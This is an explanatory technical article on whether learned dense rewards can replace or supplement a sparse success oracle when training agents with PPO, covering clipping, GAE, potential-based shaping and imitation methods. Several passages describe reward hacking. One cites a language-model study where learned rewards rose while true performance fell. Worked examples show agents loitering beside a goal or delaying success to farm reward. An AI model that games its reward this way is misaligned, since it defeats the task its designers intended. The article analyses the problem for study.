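# Can a Learned Dense Reward Match a Sparse Success Oracle? Evidence from Comparisons with PPO

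## Rewards, PPO and what it means to match a success signal

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. After each step it receives a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. For many tasks, the only fully trustworthy signal is a yes or no at the end, such as whether the robot closed the drawer or whether the answer to a sum is right. An agent with no other signal may need many attempts before one succeeds and gives it anything to learn from. Researchers have therefore used data, such as recordings of experts at work, to build reward functions that score every step. A direct way to test whether such a score can stand in for the true record of success is to train the same agent on each, with the same algorithm, and count how often it completes the task. The algorithm considered here is proximal policy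 optimisation (PPO).

### The red ball

GoToRedBall, a level in the BabyAI collection of grid worlds for training agents, illustrates the basic terms. The level is a single room containing the agent, a red ball and some other objects as distractors. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, which the level encodes as three numbers per tile. An *action* is a move the agent can make. According to Farama Foundation's *Go To Red Ball*, the level's documentation page, the agent can turn left, turn right, move forward or pick something up. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends when the agent goes to the ball or runs out of steps. A *policy* is the agent's rule of behaviour, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. In the work discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and learning means changing its weights.

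The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with a *discount* that makes later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is at most 1. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents on this level with $\gamma = 0.999$ and episodes of 100 steps, so a reward at the last step still counted for about 91% of a reward at the first. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it would have counted for about 0.003%, and the agent would have had little incentive to reach a ball on the far side of the room.

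A *success oracle* is a ground-truth check of whether the agent completed the task. A *sparse reward* is zero except on completion. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026) starts from the simplest version, in which completion earns 1 and everything else earns 0. Without a discount, the expected return is then the probability of success.

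A sparse reward and a success oracle are similar, but they can rank policies differently, as in the red ball level. The level's default reward for success is $1 - 0.9 \times (\text{steps taken}/\text{steps allowed})$, with 0 for failure. This reward is sparse, but it is higher for faster successes. With 100 steps allowed, a slow policy that always reaches the ball at step 90 averages a reward of 0.19. An erratic policy that reaches it at step 10 in half its episodes and fails in the rest averages about 0.46. The slow policy therefore ranks higher under the success oracle but lower under the default reward.

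A *dense reward* gives graded feedback at many or all steps. An obvious choice for the red ball is $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the agent's distance from the ball in tiles, counted along rows and columns. This reward is 0.17 per step at five tiles away and 0.5 at one tile away. A *learned reward* is a reward function inferred from data, and it can be a neural network or ordinary code. In GRACE, a language model writes the code based on expert behaviour. One of the programs it produced for BabyAI gives 100 for success and $1/(1+d)$ otherwise. An early version of that program counted the agent as successful if it stood next to the target, whichever way it faced. A later version requires the target to be in the cell directly in front of the agent, a small difference that matters below.

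### What PPO does with a reward

PPO belongs to the family of policy-gradient methods, which make an action more probable if it turned out well and less probable if it turned out badly. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to alternate between two phases. The agent, often in several parallel copies, acts for a fixed number of steps under its current policy. The algorithm then goes over that batch of experience several times and adjusts the weights. Going over the data more than once saves experience, but it carries a danger, because after the first adjustment the batch describes the behaviour of a policy that has already changed. The clipped objective is the guard against this:

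$$L(\theta) = \hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t(\theta)\,\hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t(\theta),\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The *probability ratio* $\rho_t$ is the new policy's probability of taking the action $a_t$ in the state $s_t$, divided by the old policy's. It equals 1 before any adjustment. The *advantage* $\hat{A}_t$ estimates how much better the action turned out than expected. The expectation comes from the *critic*, a network that PPO trains alongside the policy to predict future reward from a state. The average runs over all steps in the batch, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, typically 0.2.

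Suppose the ball is straight ahead and the agent moves forward, an action it had a 0.5 probability of choosing, and does better than the critic predicted. The advantage is positive, so the objective rises as the weights make "forward" more probable, up to 0.6, which is 1.2 times the old value. Above 0.6 the objective is flat, so this step gives no incentive to raise the probability further. If the advantage is negative, the objective is flat below 0.4 instead. The minimum in the formula makes the limit one-sided. If updates from other steps have raised the probability of "forward" to 0.7 despite its negative advantage, the full penalty still applies and pushes the probability back down. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to a trust region, a cap on the size of each update that an earlier method enforced with more computation.

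Clipping makes a large difference. Schulman and colleagues tested variants of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. Without clipping or a penalty, the objective averaged −0.39, mainly because of a collapse on one task.

Reward affects the PPO objective only through the advantage estimates and the returns that the critic learns to predict. An experimenter can therefore swap one reward for another without changing the network, clipping or batch size, which makes PPO convenient for comparing rewards. For the same reason, PPO optimizes whatever reward the experimenter supplies and has no separate measure of task success.

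### Right about success, no help in finding it

The success oracle is by definition always correct about success, but it contains no information about how to achieve it. An agent that stops one tile short of the ball earns 0, as does one that spins in a corner for 100 steps. If no episode in a batch reaches the ball, every return is the same and PPO has almost no basis for telling good actions from bad. Sapora and colleagues acknowledge both points when they call the true sparse reward an oracle and add that it "does not benefit from dense rewards".

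*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies language models trained with policy gradients and separates two properties of a reward. Accuracy is the share of pairs of outputs that the reward ranks in the right order. Reward variance is how widely its scores spread over the outputs that the current policy is likely to produce. The paper proves that low variance makes learning slow, however high the accuracy. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. For a reward of 1 or 0, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of success, so a sparse reward is least useful when the agent rarely succeeds. The variance is about 0.001 for an agent that finds the red ball once in a thousand episodes, against 0.25 for an agent that finds it half the time.

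Razin and colleagues also trained a language model of 2.8 billion parameters on several learned rewards and on the ground-truth reward, for which they used a strong existing reward model. The learned rewards ranked the model's own outputs correctly only 59 to 66% of the time, but their scores were more spread out, with variances between 0.31 and 0.63 against 0.26 for the ground truth. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward raised the ground-truth reward faster than training on the ground-truth reward directly. With longer training, the gains from the learned rewards levelled off sooner and could turn into losses through *reward hacking*, where the trained reward goes up while true performance stalls or falls. The experiments used RLOO, a lighter policy-gradient method than PPO, and a graded ground truth, so the size of the effect does not carry over to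 PPO with a yes-or-no check, though the principle probably does.

An agent with a learned reward can be ahead of one trained on the oracle's signal after a million steps, and this doesn't imply a mistake. The oracle is the right measure of a finished policy, and no policy can succeed more than 100% of the time. But an agent trained on the oracle's signal may still be improving after a million steps, so that agent's success rate is not the ceiling that the word "oracle" suggests.

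### Three senses of "match"

A claim that a learned reward matches the oracle can mean *equal final success*, where agents trained on the two rewards complete the task equally often after the same amount of training. It can mean *equal speed*, where both agents need the same amount of experience to reach a given success rate. It can also mean that the rewards themselves, before any training, *agree on the best policy*, so that whatever behaviour earns the most under one earns the most under the other. Papers do not always specify which meaning they use, and the red ball example shows that each can hold while the others fail.

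Two agents can reach the same final success rate at very different speeds. On GoToRedBall, Sapora and colleagues found a success rate of 1.00 after ten million steps both for PPO on the true sparse reward and for PPO on the learned code. Those results would be the same if one agent had got there after one million steps and the other after nine. The choice of measure changed the winner when Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with two other algorithms on 49 Atari games. On average reward over the whole of training, which favours fast learners, PPO won 30 games and ACER won 18. On the last 100 episodes of the same runs, ACER won 28 and PPO won 19.

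Two rewards can also lead to equal final success without having the same best policy. For example, the later version of the learned code gives 100 when the agent faces the ball and 0.5 for each step spent beside it facing elsewhere. With $\gamma = 0.999$, delaying success by one step loses about 0.1 and gains 0.5. If the agent can keep track of time, it therefore maximises its return by walking up to the ball, facing away from it, and turning towards it at the last moment. This agent succeeds in every episode, but under the level's default reward, which is higher for faster success, it scores close to the worst of all successful agents. The two rewards therefore have different best policies, although PPO may never find this behaviour.

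The early version of the code illustrates how a learned reward can match the oracle's learning speed without matching it in other ways. Suppose the environment ends the episode only when the agent faces the ball, while the learned reward gives 100 per step for standing next to it. Standing there without facing the ball is a *false positive*, a failure that the learned reward scores as success. At first the agent has to learn to cross the room under either reward, and it will often face the ball on arrival, so true success could well rise to 50% at the same speed under both. The two success rates then diverge, because an agent that stops beside the ball with 90 steps left can collect 9,000 by staying there and only 100 by finishing.

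Two rewards can have the same best policies and still differ in how well they train an agent. Imagine that the room is so large that random wandering almost never finds the ball. One agent receives 1 for success, and another receives the same 1 plus a bonus for each move closer and a matching deduction for each move away. If these additions equal the discounted change in a score of the state, this is *potential-based shaping*, which leaves the best policies unchanged. After a million steps, the second agent may have found a best policy while the first has yet to receive any reward.

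### Replacing the oracle or adding to it

Experiments on learned rewards come in two designs. In a *replacement test*, the agent trains on the learned reward alone, and the success oracle is used only to score the result. Sapora and colleagues ran this kind of test, with PPO on both sides of the comparison. In an *addition test*, the agent trains on the true success reward plus the learned one and is compared with an agent trained on the success reward alone. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) did this with PPO on simulated robot tasks, adding a potential-based bonus from an image-based reward model to a binary success signal. Of the eight tasks, some were solved with the sparse reward alone, most were solved only with a dense reward or the learned bonus, and one was not solved by any variant.

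A replacement test matters when there is no oracle during training, or when consulting it takes a lot of work, as it did when Tsao and colleagues trained a real robot arm and a person had to mark each success by hand. If the oracle is already available and the goal is to learn faster from it, an addition test is the relevant one.

A good result in an addition test does not show that the oracle was unnecessary. The bare distance score $1/(1+d)$ does not encode what counts as success, but in shaped form it can guide an agent across the room to where it can earn the true reward. The learned part may also need the oracle for its training. Tsao and colleagues train a classifier to tell the steps of successful episodes from those of failed ones, and add its output to the sparse reward. They prove that in deterministic environments any policy that maximises the sum also maximises true success. In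 one set of simulated tasks, the agent needed roughly half as many steps to reach 90% success as it did with the sparse reward alone. Their algorithm was not PPO, but with any algorithm the classifier would get no new training labels without the oracle.

The inference also fails in the other direction. A learned reward that perfectly replaces the oracle on GoToRedBall cannot improve final success there, because training with the sparse reward already reaches 1.00. And a learned reward that does poorly by itself may still be useful alongside a true signal that corrects its errors.

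*Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) is unusual in testing a learned reward both as a replacement for the sparse success signal and as an addition to it. The tests used two simulated manipulation tasks, with soft actor-critic instead of PPO. The reward came from a model of expert demonstrations and scored how expert-like each action was. When the uncorrected reward was used alone, performance plateaued early, apparently because the agent was rewarded for staying in familiar states. A corrected version, which subtracts the average score of random actions in the same state, came close to the success rate of an agent trained with a dense ground-truth reward. Combining the corrected version with the sparse success signal worked best of all. The replacement test alone would have suggested that the corrected reward was nearly good enough to make the success signal redundant,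 but the addition test showed that including the signal still improved results.

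## How PPO learns from sparse and dense rewards

### From rewards to advantages

When an agent reaches the red ball at the end of an episode, PPO can reinforce the earlier actions that got it there only if the advantage estimates carry the reward back to them. PPO builds those estimates out of *one-step errors*:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V(s)$ is the critic's prediction of future discounted reward from state $s$. The error is the reward $r_t$ plus the discounted prediction for the next state, minus the earlier prediction $V(s_t)$. It is positive if the step went better than predicted. When an episode ends there is no future reward, so $V$ of the final state counts as 0.

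A one-step error is only as good as the critic. The alternative is to add up all the rewards that really followed the action and subtract $V(s_t)$. That estimate is right on average, but it is noisy, because it mixes the effect of one action with the effects of every later action and with chance. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed a blend of the two, *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE):

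$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The parameter $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 0$ only the one-step error remains, and at $\lambda = 1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the actual return minus $V(s_t)$. Values in between reduce the noise but introduce a systematic error when the critic is inaccurate. In the 2015 experiments, which used an older trust-region method instead of PPO, the best values of $\lambda$ were 0.92 to 0.99 for balancing a pole on a cart and 0.96 to 0.99 for a simulated two-legged walker. With $\lambda = 0$ the systematic error ruined performance.

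Implementations compute the sum backwards from the end of the episode. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the recursion as $\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\hat{A}_{t+1}$ and uses $\hat{A}_t + V(s_t)$ as the value that the critic should learn to predict. PPO often works on segments shorter than an episode. When a segment ends before the episode does, PPO uses the critic's prediction for the last state in place of all the rewards still to come, which is called *bootstrapping*.

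### One reward, traced backwards

Suppose the agent reaches the ball at step 60 and receives 1, with no other reward, and that the whole episode falls within one segment. Let $\gamma$ be 0.999 and the untrained critic output 0 everywhere. (A real network starts with small random outputs.) The only non-zero error is then $\delta_{60} = 1$, and $\lambda$ decides how far back it reaches:

| Step | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
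|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 59 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.94 |

With $\lambda = 0.95$, the first action gets about a twentieth of the credit the last one gets. Wrong turns along the way get positive credit too. Useful moves turn up more often in the episodes that succeed, so PPO can separate them from the wrong turns, but only over many episodes.

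The same update trains the critic. Its predictions were 0, so its targets are the numbers in the table. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the prediction for the state at step 50 moves towards 0.59. The next time the agent enters that state from one with a lower predicted value, the one-step error is positive, even if the episode later fails. The critic thus begins to turn a sparse reward into graded feedback, but only after the agent has succeeded at least once.

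An accurate critic distributes the credit differently. Without discounting, $V(s)$ is the current policy's probability of success from $s$. Suppose it starts at 0.5. At step 20 the agent moves out from behind a box that blocked its way, and the probability rises to 0.8. At step 35 the agent turns the wrong way, and the probability drops to 0.7. By the last step it has climbed to 0.98. The one-step errors are +0.3 for leaving the box, −0.1 for the wrong turn and only +0.02 for the final move that earned the reward. GAE adds a share of later errors to each of these, but with an exact critic the later errors average to zero over many episodes. The wrong turn therefore gets a negative advantage on average, even though this episode succeeded.

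### Batches without a success

An agent that almost never succeeds gives the critic nothing to learn from. Consider ten parallel copies of the room, each running for 64 steps between updates. An update then uses 640 steps, or about 6.4 episodes if each lasts the full 100 steps. With a 1% success rate, the probability that a batch contains at least one success is

$$1 - 0.99^{6.4} \approx 0.06$$

so roughly one update in 16 has a success in it. At a success rate of 0.1% the figure is 0.6%, or one update in about 157. Ten million steps, the training budget that Sapora and colleagues used on this level, amount to about 15,600 updates and 100,000 episodes. A policy stuck at 0.1% would see about 100 successes in that time, and a policy stuck at one in 100,000 would expect a single one. More parallel copies raise the share of batches with a success but leave the number of successes per million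 steps where it was.

Short segments make it slightly harder to learn from a sparse reward. If an episode succeeds at step 80 and the segment boundary falls at step 64, the first 64 actions get credit only through the critic's prediction at the boundary. With an untrained critic, that prediction is near 0, so the first success teaches the agent only about the last 16 steps.

If the critic outputs exactly 0, every advantage in a batch without a success is 0, but the policy can still change. Schulman and colleagues combined the clipped objective with a squared error that trains the critic and an optional entropy bonus that favours more random behaviour. The bonus still affects the policy when the reward is 0. In practice, the critic's small random outputs produce small random advantages, which many implementations magnify by rescaling each batch of advantages to a standard spread. Training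 the critic to predict 0 everywhere also changes the policy if the two share layers. These effects make the policy drift, with no tendency to move the agent towards the ball.

PPO can learn much more from a batch of failures once the critic has learned from some successes, because moving into a promising state then produces a positive one-step error even if the episode later fails. Getting the first few successes is the hard part, and a dense reward can help most at that stage.

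### Adding a reward without changing the task

An extra reward for progress can keep an agent from reaching its goal. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 at its goal. If a designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction, a move forward gains 2 points and a move back loses 1. The bicycle then gains a point each time it goes forward and back, so with no discount or time limit, it earns more by doing this forever than by reaching the goal. Something similar happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, which Klassen quotes. Their simulated cyclist rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

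Potential-based shaping avoids this, because the agent loses by moving away what it earned by moving closer. In the paper that the slides explain, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the general form is an added reward of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for a move from $s$ to $s'$. The *potential* $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. For the red ball, the distance score $1/(1+d)$ will do. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a step from five tiles away to four earns +0.033 and the step back costs 0.034, so pacing to and fro loses slightly. Standing next to the ball costs 0.0005 per step, whereas the bare distance score would pay 0.5.

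Over an episode of $T$ steps, each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and almost everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential of the final state is 0, the only shaping term left is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions. Shaping then lowers every policy's expected return from that state by the same amount, so the policies keep their order and the optimal ones stay optimal. This is the *policy-invariance theorem*. Klassen points out that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal, which matters because training rarely reaches a perfect one. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

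The condition on final states is easy to violate. Suppose the programmer sets the potential to 0 when the agent reaches the ball but forgets to do so when time runs out at step 100. A policy that always stops beside the ball without facing it keeps a leftover of $0.999^{100} \times 0.5 \approx 0.45$. A policy that reaches the ball at step 10 in 30% of episodes, and ends the others ten tiles away, collects about 0.30 from its successes and 0.06 in leftovers. Its total is about 0.36, so the policy that never succeeds ranks higher. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) therefore requires a zero potential at time limits as well as at true endings.

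The theorem holds for any potential, including a useless one. The ideal choice is $V^*$, the expected return from each state under the best policy. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (Zou, Ren and colleagues, 2019) showed that with this potential, each optimal action has an expected shaped reward of exactly 0 and every other action has a negative one, so an agent could judge an action from its immediate reward alone. But anyone who knew $V^*$ would already have solved most of the problem, and a learned potential is in effect an estimate of $V^*$.

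### What shaping changes inside PPO

The theorem concerns which policies are best, and PPO's difficulty is finding them. To see what shaping does to an update, put the shaped reward into the one-step error and collect terms:

$$\delta'_t = r_t + \gamma\big[V(s_{t+1}) + \Phi(s_{t+1})\big] - \big[V(s_t) + \Phi(s_t)\big]$$

This is the one-step error of an agent with no shaping whose critic outputs $V + \Phi$. If the critic starts at 0, shaping is the same as starting the critic at $\Phi$. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves the corresponding result for Q-learning, which stores an estimated value for each action in each state. Given the same experience, a learner with shaping makes the same updates throughout training as a learner without shaping whose initial estimates include the potential.

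With PPO, the shaped and unshaped agents also match after the first update if the unshaped agent's critic is the fixed function $\Phi$ plus a trainable network. Both agents have the same advantages and the same gap between each prediction and its target, so their networks receive the same gradients. A potential learned from demonstrations or rankings therefore has the same effect on PPO as a pre-trained part of the critic. Schulman and colleagues had already shown in 2015 that the critic can serve as a potential, since GAE amounts to shaping the reward with the critic and then applying the steeper discount $\gamma\lambda$.

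The true value of a state under the shaped reward is $V(s) - \Phi(s)$. Once the critic has learned this value exactly, the potentials in $\delta'_t$ cancel and the errors equal those of an unshaped agent with an exact critic. Shaping can therefore speed up PPO only while the critic is wrong, and only if $\Phi$ is a better guide than the critic at that stage.

The choice of $\lambda$ matters just as much. With $\lambda = 1$ and complete episodes, the telescoping sum reduces the advantage to

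$$\hat{A}'_t = G_t - \Phi(s_t) - V(s_t)$$

where $G_t$ is the original discounted return from step $t$ onwards. The potential has become part of the *baseline*, a number subtracted from the return that depends on the state but not on the action. A baseline has no effect on the average policy gradient, because raising the probability of one action lowers the others by the same total. *Reward Propagation Using Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) notes this role of the potential in policy-gradient methods, and *Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses the same identity for a reward recovered from demonstrations, in the undiscounted case. A good baseline reduces noise. It cannot point towards a ball that the agent has never reached: if every return is 0, all the actions taken in a given state receive the same advantage, $-\Phi(s_t) - V(s_t)$. (PPO's repeated passes over a batch make this exact only for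 the first gradient step.)

With $\lambda$ below 1 the picture changes. Before any success, with a critic at 0 and complete episodes, the GAE sum works out as

$$\hat{A}'_t = -\Phi(s_t) + (1-\lambda)\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) + \gamma^2\lambda\,\Phi(s_{t+2}) + \gamma^3\lambda^2\,\Phi(s_{t+3}) + \cdots\big]$$

which is a weighted average of the potentials that followed, minus the present one. For $\lambda = 0.95$ the average looks about 20 steps ahead. If the agent is five tiles from the ball, walks straight up to it and stays beside it for a long time, the action that began the walk has an advantage of about +0.3. Staying five tiles away has an advantage of about 0. PPO now has a reason to approach the ball, although no episode has succeeded. Bootstrapping has a similar effect even at $\lambda = 1$, since a segment that stops mid-episode leaves the potential of its last state in the sum. Actions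 then get credit for where the agent stood at the cut.

This guidance is temporary. As long as the agent never succeeds, the true value of each state under the shaped reward is $-\Phi(s)$, and the critic gradually learns to predict it. Once it has, every one-step error is 0 and PPO drifts again, so the agent has to find the ball before then. The potential-based bonus in *Rewarding DINO* let PPO solve tasks that it could not solve from the success signal alone, presumably by guiding it while the critic was still learning. The guidance from a bare dense reward does not fade in this way, because the reward gives some policies higher returns than others and PPO keeps responding to the difference. For the same reason, nothing prevents a bare dense reward from changing the task.

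### When the guarantee holds and shaping still fails

Adding a constant to every potential leaves the differences between states unchanged, and the theorem still holds, but the constant affects training. Suppose the potential for the red ball is $10 + 1/(1+d)$. When the agent reaches the ball from the next tile, the potential falls from 10.5 to 0, so the step that completes the task gets a reward of $1 - 10.5 = -9.5$. Until the critic has learned to predict the drop, PPO with $\lambda = 0.95$ makes that successful action less likely.

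Müller and Kudenko studied such offsets in 2025 with Q-learning, on a grid where the agent had to walk between opposite corners. The potential was a rescaled distance to the goal, which is a nearly perfect guide. They tried initial value estimates of −1, 0 and 1 and several offsets. When the only reward was 1 at the goal, the agent learned the optimal route within 250,000 steps only if the offset matched the initial estimate. When the reward was instead −1 per step, the matching offset was large and negative, so the agent received a large positive shaping reward whenever an episode ended, even at a time limit. Some runs converged quickly, but in others the agent got stuck returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out.

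The offset also mattered with neural networks. Müller and Kudenko trained a deep Q-learning agent on Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, using speed as the potential. Only two of the offsets they tested led to reliable solutions, and the better one cancelled the constant step penalty. Q-learning agents choose the action with the highest estimated value, so a wrong offset can keep them repeating an early choice or endlessly trying new ones. PPO samples actions from probabilities, so it is less exposed to this problem, but the jump at the end of an episode affects both methods.

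Discounting adds a smaller distortion. With a positive potential, a step forward gets a negative shaped reward if the potential rises by less than $\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\Phi(s)$. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and a robot arm's potential climbs evenly from 0 to 0.9 over 500 steps, each step adds 0.0018. Once the potential passes about 0.18, every step has a negative shaped reward, even though the arm is still making progress. Standing still would get an even lower reward, so progress still ranks higher, but a designer can no longer read a negative reward as a sign of a wrong move.

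A learned potential introduces its own errors. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) asked a small vision-language model which of two camera images was closer to the goal. They trained a potential on the answers and capped it at 0.9, below the success reward of 1, so that reaching the goal was always rewarded. They tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, with five runs each, using soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored experience, instead of PPO. On the five tasks where the model's answers were clearly better than chance, the agent learned faster with shaping than with the sparse reward alone. Adding the learned score directly to the sparse reward, instead of using it as a potential, worked about as well on two of those five tasks and interfered with learning on the other three.

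The model's answers did not have to be very accurate for shaping to help. On a button-pressing task they were right 59% of the time, and shaping still beat a hand-written dense reward. On two tasks where accuracy was no better than guessing, shaping improved only slightly on the sparse reward. To isolate the effect of accuracy, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a labeller of known accuracy on one door-opening task and ran each setting 20 times. The agent learned clearly faster once accuracy reached 60%. Labels that were wrong more often than right slowed early learning, but the agent still learned the task even when every label was wrong. This strongly supports the theorem's practical value, although SAC's own exploration must have found the first successes in the worst cases.

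A fixed camera may also hide what matters, such as whether the gripper is touching the handle, and then no labeller could rank the images correctly. The sum still telescopes, because the potentials cancel whatever they are based on. But PPO can have trouble when the potential and the critic have different inputs. If the potential depends on a camera image and the critic has only joint positions, the critic cannot learn to predict $-\Phi$ exactly, and with $\lambda$ below 1 the remaining error can keep biasing the policy after the early window has closed. The mismatch may also help. Wiewiora suggested that a potential could benefit an agent with a restricted representation of the state by supplying information that its value estimates lack.

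The guarantee fails when the potential depends on the action. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) examines a method that converts any advice into a learned potential $\Phi(s, a)$. The method's inventors had claimed that the best policy stays the same if the potential starts at zero. Their proof is flawed because the current $\Phi(s_t, a_t)$ remains after the other shaping terms cancel, and it differs between actions, so it can change which action looks best. On a grid of four cells, bad advice left the agent permanently on a poor route. Adding the potential back when choosing an action restored the optimum, but the corrected agent learned more slowly with good advice than with none. PPO does not choose actions by comparing their values, so it has no step where that correction could be made. The remaining potential enters the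 advantage directly, and because it varies with the action, it is not a baseline, even at $\lambda = 1$.

Learned bonuses often depend on actions or on the whole history of training, and several methods try to keep them from changing the optimal policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards, using a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. One method adds the bonus during the episode and subtracts it all at the end. Because of the discount, the amount subtracted grows by a factor of $1/\gamma$ per step, or about 23,000 over 1,000 steps with $\gamma = 0.99$. Agents trained this way never scored a point, though Forbes and colleagues ran each version only once. Subtracting the bonus after a single step worked better, but still did significantly worse than the unmodified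 bonus over ten runs. Fading the bonus out halfway through training worked well at first, but performance collapsed as the bonus disappeared.

Their own method allows bonuses that depend on the action. It uses the critics' estimates to check whether the bonus would make an action look better than average when it is worse than average for the game score, or the reverse, and corrects the bonus only in those cases. The best version, which phases in the corrections as the critics improve, beat the plain bonus over 20 runs (p = 0.038). The method's proof assumes accurate value estimates and a training algorithm that settles only on policies with no strictly better policy nearby. When rewards are rare, the value estimates are least accurate at the start of training, when the agent most needs the bonus.

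## How dense rewards are learned from demonstrations, rankings and outcomes

### With or without the oracle

The source of a learned reward determines what a replacement test can show. Some rewards are learned from data that needs no success check, such as demonstrations or a description of the task. If an agent trained on such a reward completes the task as often as one trained on the true signal, an engineer with demonstrations and no success check could have got the same result. For other rewards, the experimenter records which episodes the oracle labeled successful and trains a model on those labels to score individual steps. A good result then shows that the success signal is easier to learn from once a model has spread it over the episode, but the signal was still necessary. Process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of a language model's solution, have been trained in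 both ways.

The difference in labelling effort can be large. On the red ball level, an agent trained on the true reward needs a success or failure label for each of its 100,000 or more episodes. Sapora and colleagues built GRACE's reward for the same level from eight expert trajectories and some random trajectories.

Demonstrations can still contain information from the oracle. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, and Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained their expert policies on the true reward, then withheld it from the method being tested. In BabyAI, Sapora and colleagues used a scripted bot as the expert and counted only the last state of each expert trajectory as a positive example. Because the level ends on success, that state is effectively a success label, although eight such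 labels take far less effort to collect than 100,000.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the problem of finding a reward function that explains observed behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) sets out the problem and characterises all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. There are usually many such rewards. Suppose an expert always takes the shortest route to the red ball. With discounting, a reward of 1 at the ball explains this, and so does a reward of 100. A penalty of 1 for every step until the agent arrives also explains it, as does any potential-based shaping of these rewards. Even a reward of 0 everywhere fits, because it makes every policy optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that the ambiguity remains even with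 perfect information about optimal behaviour.

A common way to exclude the zero reward is to assume that the expert is slightly random and prefers better trajectories without always choosing the best. In a deterministic environment, *maximum-entropy* inverse reinforcement learning gives a trajectory $\tau$ the probability

$$p(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big)$$

and looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. Under a reward of 0, all action sequences of the same length are equally likely. With four possible actions, the expert's exact six-step route would then have a probability of 1 in 4,096. A reward at the ball makes that route much more probable, so it fits better.

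This does not remove the ambiguity due to shaping. Fu and colleagues show that a method that learns only from optimal behaviour cannot in general distinguish the true reward from a shaped version of it, unless the experimenter restricts the form of the reward. This is mostly harmless for a new PPO agent in the same environment, since shaping preserves the best policies and may speed up learning, but it matters when the environment changes. For example, a learned reward that scores state-action pairs might reward moving forward in a certain corridor because this brought the expert closer to the ball. If someone then blocks the corridor, the agent still earns the same reward for trying to move forward, even though it no longer gets closer to the ball.

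A finite set of demonstrations also lacks evidence about how to score behaviour the expert never shows. An untrained PPO agent often spins in a corner, for example, but the expert never does. Most methods therefore need examples of non-expert behaviour, and many take them from the agent itself.

### GAIL and AIRL

*Generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), the method that Ho and Ermon introduced, trains a classifier called the *discriminator* to tell the expert's steps from the agent's. Let $D(s,a)$ be the classifier's estimate of the probability that a state and action came from the expert. (Ho and Ermon define it the other way round, as high for the agent.) Training raises

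$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[\log(1 - D(s,a))]$$

The agent's reward is $-\log(1 - D(s,a))$, which is high for steps that the discriminator classifies as expert. The algorithm repeatedly collects new episodes, updates the discriminator on them, and updates the policy on the resulting reward. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the predecessor of PPO, for the policy update.

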